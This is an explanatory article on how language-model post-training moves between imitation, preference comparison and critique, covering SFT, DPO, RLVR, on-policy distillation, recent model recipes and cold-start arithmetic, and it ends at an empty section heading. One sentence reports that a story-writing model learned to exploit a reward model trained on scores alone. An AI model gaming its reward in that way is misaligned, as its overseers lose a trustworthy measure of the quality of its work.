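# When to move a language model's training from imitation to comparison to critique

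## What are imitation, comparison and critique as ways of training a model?

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In post-training, developers can give the model three main kinds of feedback: good answers to copy (imitation), judgments of which of two answers is better (comparison), and written explanations of what is wrong with an answer (critique). They have usually used them in that order. There is less agreement on whether that order is best and how a developer should decide when to move on.

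Pretraining produces a model that can write many kinds of text, both good and bad. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes without reproducing them, and a model should know of a misconception that half of all people hold without asserting it half the time. Post-training has to select the wanted behaviour from this range.

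Formally, the model gives every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability, which is a product over the answer's tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2})\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $T$ for the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The prompt and those earlier tokens together form the prefix. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks an action in each state. The state is the prefix and the action is the next token. Every training method below changes the model's next-token probabilities.

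An invented example shows how the kinds of feedback differ. A newspaper article reports that a town council will close the Mill Street bridge for repairs and reopen it in March. A model asked to summarise the article writes, "The council will close the Mill Street bridge for repairs until May." The only wrong word is "May", which should be "March".

| Feedback | What a labeler supplies | What training does with it |
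|---|---|---|
| Imitation | "The council will close the Mill Street bridge for repairs until March." | Raises the probability of that sentence |
| Comparison | A judgement that the March summary is better than the May summary | Raises the March summary relative to the May summary |
| Critique | "The reopening date is wrong. The article gives March." | Nothing directly: a person or model must first turn the text into a revised answer, a preference or a score |

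### Imitation

The standard form of imitation is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ prompts with good answers, written by people or by another model, and minimise the loss that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}\big)$$

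Here $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th prompt and $y^{(i)}$ its example answer. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the example answers. The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so every token of the demonstration adds its own term, and "council" and "bridge" count in the same way as "March". The May summary does not appear in the formula. Its probability may fall as the March summary's rises, but nothing in the training data marks it as a mistake.

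SFT shares a known weakness with behaviour cloning, the older practice of training robots and game players to copy an expert. The model trains on prefixes from the demonstrations, but in use it continues from prefixes it wrote itself. After an early mistake, it may have to continue from a prefix that no demonstration covers. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites the classic worst-case result. If the learner errs at a small rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, its total error over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$, so doubling the length of an answer can quadruple the total error.

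### Comparison

Training on comparisons requires some link between "this answer is better" and a number that an algorithm can maximise. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a labeler preferring one answer depends only on the gap between scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

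The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any gap into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of one point gives 73 percent and a gap of three gives 95. A reward model is a network that learns such scores. Training lowers the following loss, in which $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

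Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to all of those scores changes none of the predictions, so comparisons can show that one summary is better than another without showing whether either is good.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards high scores. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it has seen, the objective includes a penalty for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

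$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers written by the model being trained. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets its weight.

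This objective has an exact solution. Writing the reward as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and collecting terms turns the whole expression into a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and one particular distribution. A KL divergence cannot go below zero, so the best policy is that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

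The new probability is proportional to the old one times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model writes the May summary 30 percent of the time and the March summary 10 percent, and the reward model scores March two points higher. The odds of March against May start at one to three. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy has these odds multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.4, so March becomes roughly 2.5 times as likely as May. With $\beta = 0.5$, March is about 18 times as likely, and with $\beta = 4$, May is still more likely.

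Under this formula, an answer that has zero probability in the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its reward. An answer with a probability of one in a billion could become more likely in principle, but the model would almost never write it during training, so it would rarely if ever be rewarded. Researchers call this problem a cold start, and it is one of the main arguments for putting imitation first.

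Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same solution to do without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Let $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The loss is then

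$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and the change is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as reinforcement learning for controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. Their method still relies on imitation, because it uses an SFT model as the reference. Where none is available, they make a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone.

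### Critique

A critique is a text that describes what is wrong with an answer, and often where the fault is and how to fix it. The model that writes it, called the critic, can be the same model that wrote the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) separates two tasks. In the critique task, a model receives a question and an answer and points out a flaw. In conditional refinement, it also receives the critique and writes a better answer. One example is a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the refinement kept the kingdom but put it in Minecraft.

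Critique has no loss function of its own, as demonstrations have SFT, so developers have to convert the text into some other signal. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a way to convert it into imitation. A model writes several refinements using the feedback, a scoring function picks the one that best incorporates it, and SFT trains the model to produce that refinement from the original prompt. A developer could also pair the revised summary with the original and run DPO on the two, or give the critique to the person or reward model that scores the May summary, so that the wrong date is already flagged.

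The conversion also requires a model that can act on a critique, since otherwise it produces no useful revision. When the feedback was to remove certain offensive words from a sentence, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* reports that the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 percent of the time and the smallest version 1 percent. A critic is needed too. Saunders and colleagues trained theirs by SFT on critiques that labelers had written, so their critique stage itself used imitation.

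### How much each signal carries, and what it costs

A demonstration gives the model a full target. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to about 17 bits, so a summary of a dozen tokens can carry at most about 200 bits. A single pairwise comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, and in practice less because labelers disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's early assistant InstructGPT, reports that its labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. Two labelers would agree about that often if each independently picked the better answer 84 percent of the time, in which case each label carries roughly a third of a bit.

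Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same counting to reinforcement learning. An episode (one complete answer and its score) supplies a roughly fixed number of bits regardless of the answer's length, while supervised training supplies more bits as the number of tokens grows. In one of the company's experiments, a model answered about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which comes to about 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. Training an add-on of only three million parameters worked as well as training the full model. This result fits the argument, but it is indirect evidence of how little information the training supplied.

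Counting bits can mislead, however. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026) points out that reinforcement learning often brings large gains within a few hundred steps, and that SFT on a model's own successful answers does worse despite offering far more bits. It argues that most of the bits in a text concern incidental wording, while the reward concerns only success at the task. The essay is speculative by its own account and reports no new experiment, but the bridge summary illustrates its point. A capable model already finds "The council will close the" quite predictable, so nearly everything worth learning from the demonstration is in one word, the month. The comparison's single bit is about whether that word should be March or May.

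A critique can point directly to that word. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), a stronger model stood in for a human expert and graded short stories by an eight-billion-parameter model, giving written reasoning and a score. Reward models that learned from the full written assessments held up much better under training than those that learned from the scores alone, which the story-writing model soon learned to exploit. In *LILO* (2025), which is about tuning designs to a decision-maker's preferences, one sentence of feedback could do better than 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons. That ratio shouldn't be assumed to hold for language model training, and *LILO* also notes that the effort of writing a sentence is hard to measure on the same scale as the effort of making a comparison.

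Comparisons require the least work from labelers. A labeler must be able to do a task to demonstrate it, but can compare two results just by recognising the better one, and Rafailov and colleagues describe such judgements as often easier to collect. Ranking several answers at once reduces the work per comparison further. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeler between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, although these overlap so heavily that treating them as independent examples made the reward model overfit. A critique takes more work than a comparison because the labeler has to find the fault and explain it.

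### Whose answers the model trains on

The source of the answers matters as well as the feedback on them. Training is on-policy when the current model wrote the answers it learns from, and off-policy when they came from elsewhere: a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. In Song and Zheng's strict use of the term, an answer stops being on-policy as training changes the model that wrote it, even if the answer is scored again. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from offline versus online training, which concerns whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing.

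Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) explains the trade-off through chess. Off-policy imitation resembles watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions a beginner rarely reaches. On-policy reinforcement learning resembles playing games without a coach and hearing only who won. The gradients, which give the direction of each update, show the same thing. As Jiang and colleagues set them out, with the sign chosen so that both describe an improvement, they are

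$$\text{SFT: } \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \qquad \text{RL: } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

SFT trains on answers from a dataset, while reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and weights each one by a reward. The source of the answers and the kind of feedback can vary separately. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that a teacher can supply probabilities, critiques or preferences on a student's own output or on a fixed collection. For instance, DPO on a stored set of pairs is comparison without on-policy data. So if a model improves when an experiment moves it from SFT to reinforcement learning, the gain may come from the new kind of feedback, the new source of answers, or both.

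Most current experiments on switching use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in the second stage, rather than human preferences or critiques. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name. RLVR keeps the objective with the KL penalty but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For example, a mathematics answer gets a fixed reward if it matches the known result and zero otherwise. For the bridge summary, a program could check that the word "March" appears, but not whether the summary reads well or leaves out something important. Findings about RLVR may therefore not hold for the many tasks where quality is a matter of judgement.

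On-policy distillation (OPD) is the other signal that appears often. The student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model reports how probable it finds each token. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab uses, training lowers the reverse KL divergence, which at each position averages

$$\log\pi_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

over the tokens that the student samples. A good teacher with the article in front of it would give "May" a low probability and leave the rest of the sentence almost alone, so OPD locates a fault much as a critique does, but in numbers. It has a gap that a good critique lacks. Song and Zheng point out that when the teacher scores only the token the student chose, the update suppresses that token without identifying the right replacement. "May" goes down, and "March" gains little if the student hardly considered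 it.

To compare the two signals directly, Thinking Machines Lab trained a small base model by RLVR on mathematics, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Distillation brought the copy to the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70, and it used 50 to 100 times less computation. The comparison somewhat overstates distillation's advantage, because reinforcement learning had already found the strategy that the copy learned.

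### How the usual order arose

The sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning became standard through InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Building on earlier work on summarisation, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then collected rankings of model answers to 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on them. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning against the reward model on 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining.

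Each step in this design depended on the one before it. The SFT model generated most of the answers that labelers ranked, was the starting point for both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and served as the reference in the KL penalty. Labelers rated SFT above plain GPT-3 and the full procedure above SFT, which shows that each stage improved the ratings when done in this order. The main comparisons did not test other orders.

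Critique was introduced because comparisons work only if people can tell which answer is better, and that becomes doubtful when the answer is a large codebase or a scientific paper. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI therefore planned to train models on human feedback first and then to train models that help people evaluate answers, for example by writing critiques. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, labelers given critiques found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries than labelers without them. In OpenAI's plan, critique comes after comparison, when tasks become too hard for people to judge unaided, and it mainly serves to improve the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had suggested that labelers might edit or critique answers instead of comparing them, since comparisons were not necessarily the most efficient signal. OpenAI also warned that help from an AI system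 can amplify even subtle biases and inconsistencies in that system.

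## In what order do developers use them today?

Most developers still put imitation at or near the start of post-training, but they no longer agree on what should come last. The final stage may be reinforcement learning, training on preferences, distillation from specialist models or a second round of SFT. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (August 2026), Nathan Lambert and Timbers, who worked together on the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, trace how the recipes diverged.

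### From three stages to a loop

Ai2's Tülu 3 recipe (November 2024) runs SFT, DPO, and RLVR once each, in that order. Olmo 3, which Ai2 released about a year later, applies the same sequence to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Meta's Llama 3 (July 2024), which had no reinforcement learning stage, alternated imitation and comparison for six rounds. In each round, a reward model picked the best of several sampled answers, SFT trained the model on those picks, and DPO followed.

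DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made reinforcement learning the main stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek began with a brief round of SFT on curated examples of long reasoning, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It next sampled answers from the resulting model, kept the best, and used them for a second round of SFT. A final round of reinforcement learning completed the recipe. (DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, mainly as a source of reasoning behaviour for the full run.)

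Timbers points out that SFT had been a generally useful stage, but in R1 its main purpose was to solve the cold start before reinforcement learning. In the second round of SFT, the model copies its own filtered answers instead of someone else's, as in the first round. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, finds much the same sequence in Alibaba's Qwen3 and describes the frontier pipeline as a loop in which each stage produces material for the next.

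### Many specialists, one student

The next change came from a problem with running reinforcement learning on everything at once. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" effect, in which training that improves one skill makes another worse. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds that as the number of training tasks grows, each domain supplies only a few examples to any batch. Both companies responded with multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which Xiaomi introduced in January 2026. It works as follows:

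1. Developers fine-tune a base model on demonstrations, so that it can follow instructions.
2. They train separate copies as specialists in mathematics, coding, web search and other domains, mostly by reinforcement learning.
3. A single student model answers prompts from all the domains.
4. The specialist in each answer's domain acts as the teacher, and on-policy distillation pulls the student's token probabilities towards the specialist's.

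As with a single teacher, the push on each token is the specialist's log-probability minus the student's. If the student gave "May" a probability of 60 percent in the bridge summary and the specialist gives it 1 percent, the push is $\log(0.01/0.60)$, about −4.1, which is strongly downwards. One answer per prompt is enough because each answer receives a signal at every token. In its RLVR stage, NVIDIA sampled 16 answers to each prompt because the algorithm scores each answer relative to the others in its group. In distillation it sampled one and found no benefit from more.

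The versions differ in how much they rely on imitation alone. By default, Xiaomi adds a reward for the final outcome to the specialist's signal, so its last stage mixes distillation with reinforcement learning. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a version with seven specialists and no outcome reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one with more than ten specialists and a loss that compares the student's and specialist's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, not only for the token the student chose. This closes the gap that Song and Zheng identified in the single-token version, because training can now raise the probability of "March" directly as well as lower that of "May". DeepSeek says it chose this loss because the single-token estimate was noisy and often made training unstable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade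 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as other models that combine specialists in related ways.

DeepSeek provides the clearest example of a new final stage. V3.2 (December 2025) trained six specialists, combined them in one model by SFT and finished with a mixed run of reinforcement learning. V4 (April 2026) still trains specialists, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning, but it replaced the final mixed run with on-policy distillation, so a form of imitation now comes last. Unlike in SFT, the model trains on its own answers in this stage, and much of what it copies is behaviour that the specialists learned through reinforcement learning.

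In Xiaomi's results, distillation raised the student's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above the specialist's 93.9. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, although the best available teacher for that skill was the student's own earlier version. NVIDIA's results varied more. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the student's score rose from 44.5 to 54.0, passing its specialist's 50.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the student closed only 17 percent of the gap to its specialist.

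*Nemotron 3 Ultra* attributes the weak result to the method. A specialist can score only what the student writes, so it can teach little about a line of reasoning that the student almost never attempts. Training with a reward has the same cold-start problem.

NVIDIA also found that distillation from specialist teachers worked poorly when their SFT data differed from the student's, probably because the student's answers were unlike the teachers' training data. It therefore gave the student a light round of SFT on the teachers' data before distillation. On GDPval, a test of professional office work, the student started at 28.9 and reached 46.7 with this warmup but only 35.3 without it. On BrowseComp, which tests difficult web searches, it scored 44.4 with the warmup and 33.0 without. The warmup made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Few frontier reports test a single stage this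 directly, though some of the gain may come from the extra demonstrations rather than from a better match between student and teacher.

### Recipes that end differently

Other developers released models in 2026 without using MOPD. According to Interconnects, Kimi K2.5 goes from SFT on text to joint reinforcement learning on text and images. GLM-5 goes from SFT to three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agentic tasks (using tools over many steps) and general ability, with some distillation between stages.

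Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 starts with reinforcement learning. The company trains three specialists from a mid-trained base model, one that continued next-token training on more selective data after pretraining. According to kenhuangus in *Agentic AI*, one specialist covers science and competition coding, another covers agentic coding and tool use, and the third covers helpfulness and safety. Microsoft then combines the specialists through SFT on their outputs and finishes with another run of reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) says it relies so heavily on reinforcement learning because it wants capabilities to be "learned, not inherited", as it considers intelligence copied through distillation harder to steer.

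Recipes from the autumn of 2026 also end in different ways. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models released together in November. For the largest, with 375 billion parameters, the developers trained five specialists by reinforcement learning and merged them by combining their weights, which took a few minutes. They then tested the merged model and used SFT to repair the weaknesses they found, such as trouble with unfamiliar agent software. This final SFT took 8.6 days, against 4.7 for the reinforcement learning. The recipe has no opening SFT stage, but the model had already learned by imitation during mid-training, which included instruction-following data and records of agents at work in the model's chat format.

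The smaller K2-Horizon models finish training differently. Long training had made the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models prone to repetitive loops, so the developers added a short preference stage after SFT, using pairs drawn from the models' own looping outputs. The smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, finishes with MOPD instead of SFT. The developers say they fitted each recipe to what the model could do, so model size may matter when choosing an order.

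Xiaomi has since revised its approach. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), published in October, describes a short SFT stage followed by one large run of reinforcement learning that mixes coding, tool use, design and cybersecurity. During that run, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and scores in other domains also improved. Mixing domains in one run therefore doesn't have to produce the see-saw that Xiaomi described in January, at least with enough computation and the right balance of tasks. Distillation still comes last, but it now also covers work that is hard to check automatically, such as developing a long game. Some of the teachers for this work learned only from demonstrations.

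*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts on-policy distillation between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages. The last is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method InstructGPT used, and it aims to improve open-ended answers that no automatic check can score. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models from the same developer, but only Super has an MOPD stage. MOPD also works for very small models, such as the one with 0.6 billion parameters in *IronLLM* (2026).

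In the table, "RL" stands for reinforcement learning and "specialists" for models trained separately on one domain each.

| Model | Date | Published order of stages |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT → DPO → RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Brief SFT → RL → SFT on filtered outputs → RL |
| Olmo 3 | Late 2025 | SFT → DPO → RLVR |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | SFT → specialists → MOPD |
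| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | SFT → RL on text and images |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | SFT → reasoning RL → agentic RL → general RL |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | Specialists (SFT, then RL) → MOPD |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | SFT → RLVR → light SFT → MOPD, in two rounds |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | RL specialists → SFT on their outputs → RL |
| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | SFT → six RL and agent stages → RLHF |
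| Muse Glimmer 30B | October 2026 | SFT → on-policy distillation → RL, including RLHF |
| MiMo-V2.6 | October 2026 | Short SFT → mixed RL → MOPD |
| K2-Horizon 375B | November 2026 | RL specialists → merged weights → SFT |

### What became of DPO

DPO appears in only two rows of the table, both for Ai2 recipes. Timbers says that after DeepSeek-R1, nearly all the leading recipes except Olmo 3 dropped DPO as a separate stage and moved preferences into the reward for reinforcement learning.

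The 2026 reports largely support what he says. One of NVIDIA's specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra is a chat model that went through several rounds of RLHF. Its reward model compares two answers, reasons about them, then scores and ranks them. The student then learns from this specialist through distillation, so human preferences reach it through the reward model and then the specialist. NVIDIA also included RLHF data when training its specialist for instruction-following and factual accuracy, to keep that model from overfitting to narrow tasks. In Xiaomi's newest recipe, a grading model ranks the programs that pass their tests and shifts credit towards the better ones. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the usual single-score reward model with one that judges answers against written criteria.

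Lambert suggests that DPO had mostly been fixing small flaws left by imitation. Much of Olmo 3's SFT data came from other companies' models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek, and differed a good deal from what the base model would have written, which left flaws for DPO to fix. A laboratory that generates its SFT data with models closely related to its own has fewer of these flaws, so DPO adds less. He still thinks DPO is a cheap way for a team starting out to make gains. The preference stage in the two smaller K2-Horizon models fits his account, since it repairs one specific fault after SFT.

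Timbers is less sure that the decline reflects evidence. He points to NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron 3 Super, which kept a traditional RLHF stage after several rounds of reinforcement learning and improved a lot from it. He thinks developers made some of these changes more because of fashion than because of rigorous ablations, experiments that remove one component and measure the effect.

### What the recipes can prove

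A laboratory's recipe also depends on how it organises its staff, not just on how models learn best. Lambert says that running a complicated recipe means "wrangling an org chart". Ai2 wanted Tülu 3 to beat the results of Llama 3's post-training but could not expand its organisation to match Meta's, and Lambert gives this as a major reason why Tülu 3's recipe has three simple stages. Specialist models suit a large company because separate teams can train them in parallel. NVIDIA's extra round of SFT corrected a mismatch that arose because teams had developed the student and the teachers at the same time, many of them with their own data.

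A successful release shows that an order can work at scale. The variety in the table also shows that a strong model does not have to end with any one kind of feedback. K2-Horizon's largest model finishes with SFT and MiMo-V2.6 with distillation, and both compete with strong models of their time.

The releases don't show which order is better, because developers change the data, the base model, the amount of computation and the stages together. MiMo-V2.6's larger model scores 71.9 on DeepSWE, up from its predecessor's 19.0, but Xiaomi also changed its mid-training, its optimiser and the scale of its reinforcement learning, so the new order may explain little of the gain. Strong recipes contradict each other even on narrower choices. Timbers notes that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both vary the randomness of sampling during reinforcement learning, but one report recommends starting high and going low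 while the other recommends the reverse. He also says it is unclear how much on-policy distillation improves on fine-tuning a student on the specialists' outputs. DeepSeek-V4 and MAI-Thinking-1 differ on which of these two methods they use.

Closed laboratories disclose little about their order of training, and Lambert warns that even in open reports, similar recipes may look different because developers choose different details to describe. He would like NVIDIA to release its specialists and the student's intermediate versions so that outside researchers could study the distillation stage from the same starting point. K2-Horizon's developers have already done part of this by publishing 380 checkpoints, which cover every training stage of all six models.

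## Why begin with imitation, and can it be skipped?

Most of these recipes begin with imitation to avoid a cold start, so the value of an initial SFT stage depends on how often the model already succeeds without it.

### The arithmetic of a cold start

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

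$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the group's mean, and the model learns nothing from the group about solving the problem. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ produces at least one right answer in a group of $G$ answers with probability $1-(1-p)^G$.

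The table gives this chance for groups of eight. Its last two columns give the success rate at the KL-regularised optimum, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| Starting probability | Groups of 8 with a right answer | Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.003 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.03 | 0.996 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 0.40 | Over 0.999 |

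If the model starts with a 0.001 probability of giving a right answer, it has to write about 1,000 answers for each group that provides a training signal. If a round of SFT raised that probability to 0.2, about 100 times as many groups would provide one. Larger groups help much less, because at 0.001 even a group of 64 answers would contain a right one only 6 percent of the time.

The KL penalty is a separate obstacle. With $\beta = 1$, even the best possible policy gives the rare answer a probability of only 0.003, no matter how many samples the developer draws. Lowering $\beta$ mostly removes this limit, but the model still has to find the answer by sampling.

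GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the optimum. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that a right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ if the success rate $p$ is known exactly. The advantage is 2 at a success rate of 0.2 and about 32 at 0.001, so rare successes are reinforced much more strongly. With $\beta = 1$, Mroueh's formula takes a model from 0.2 to about 0.68, compared with 0.40 without the division. In practice, the algorithm estimates the success rate from the group, so one success among eight answers gets an advantage of about 2.6 whatever the true rate. At a true rate of 0.001, almost every group has no successes.

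These figures are calculated as if all prompts were equally hard. A model with an average success rate of 1 percent on a dataset may solve a few of the problems quite often, and can learn from those first.

### A little imitation before preferences

Offline DPO should suffer less from this problem, because its dataset contains a good answer to every prompt and the model doesn't have to find one. But *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) still found a cold start when running DPO directly on base models.

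They studied how to divide a fixed annotation budget between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs for DPO. Their more than 1,000 training runs covered budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples and models under 10 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each budget, they gave SFT 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent of the examples. They trained and tested each of four skills separately:

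- **Summarisation and helpfulness:** GPT-4o judged how often the model's answer beat a reference answer.
- **Instruction following:** IFEval checked whether answers obeyed explicit instructions.
- **Grade-school mathematics:** GSM8K, a set of word problems, tested whether the final number was right.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more examples, the best results came from making a larger share of them preference pairs, often three for every demonstration. The split mattered enough that, on every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT.

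Dropping SFT entirely hurt performance, especially in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples and reduced SFT's share of that budget from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to zero. Giving SFT even less than 10 percent improved GSM8K results by 15 to 20 percent over DPO alone. Instruction following improved more gradually.

One sample problem shows what the demonstrations contributed. Two pairs of heels, one at \$33 and the other at twice that, together cost five dollars less than a pair of boots. The base model answered that the boots cost \$200 and gave no working. After training on 10,000 preference pairs without SFT, it attempted some algebra and then repeated the same meaningless line. With 1,000 demonstrations, it laid out clear steps but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them, and got \$94. With 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference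 pairs, it reached the right answer, \$104.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers read 50 answers from each model. The base model often replied with a word or phrase even when the prompt asked for numbered steps. DPO alone encouraged some reasoning but didn't teach the format. Answers averaged 568 characters after DPO alone and 446 after SFT followed by DPO, compared with 457 in the training data.

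Raghavendra and colleagues think DPO's penalty for moving away from the base model made the step-by-step style harder to learn. They tested this by weakening the penalty, lowering $\beta$ from its default of 0.1, but mathematics scores improved only slightly. The penalty therefore probably explains only part of the cold-start problem. Some of the rest may come from a mismatch between the base model and the offline pairs. They sampled the answers in the mathematics pairs from a Llama model that had already learned from 1,000 demonstrations, so the pairs resembled that model's output much more than the base model's.

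#### What the examples cost

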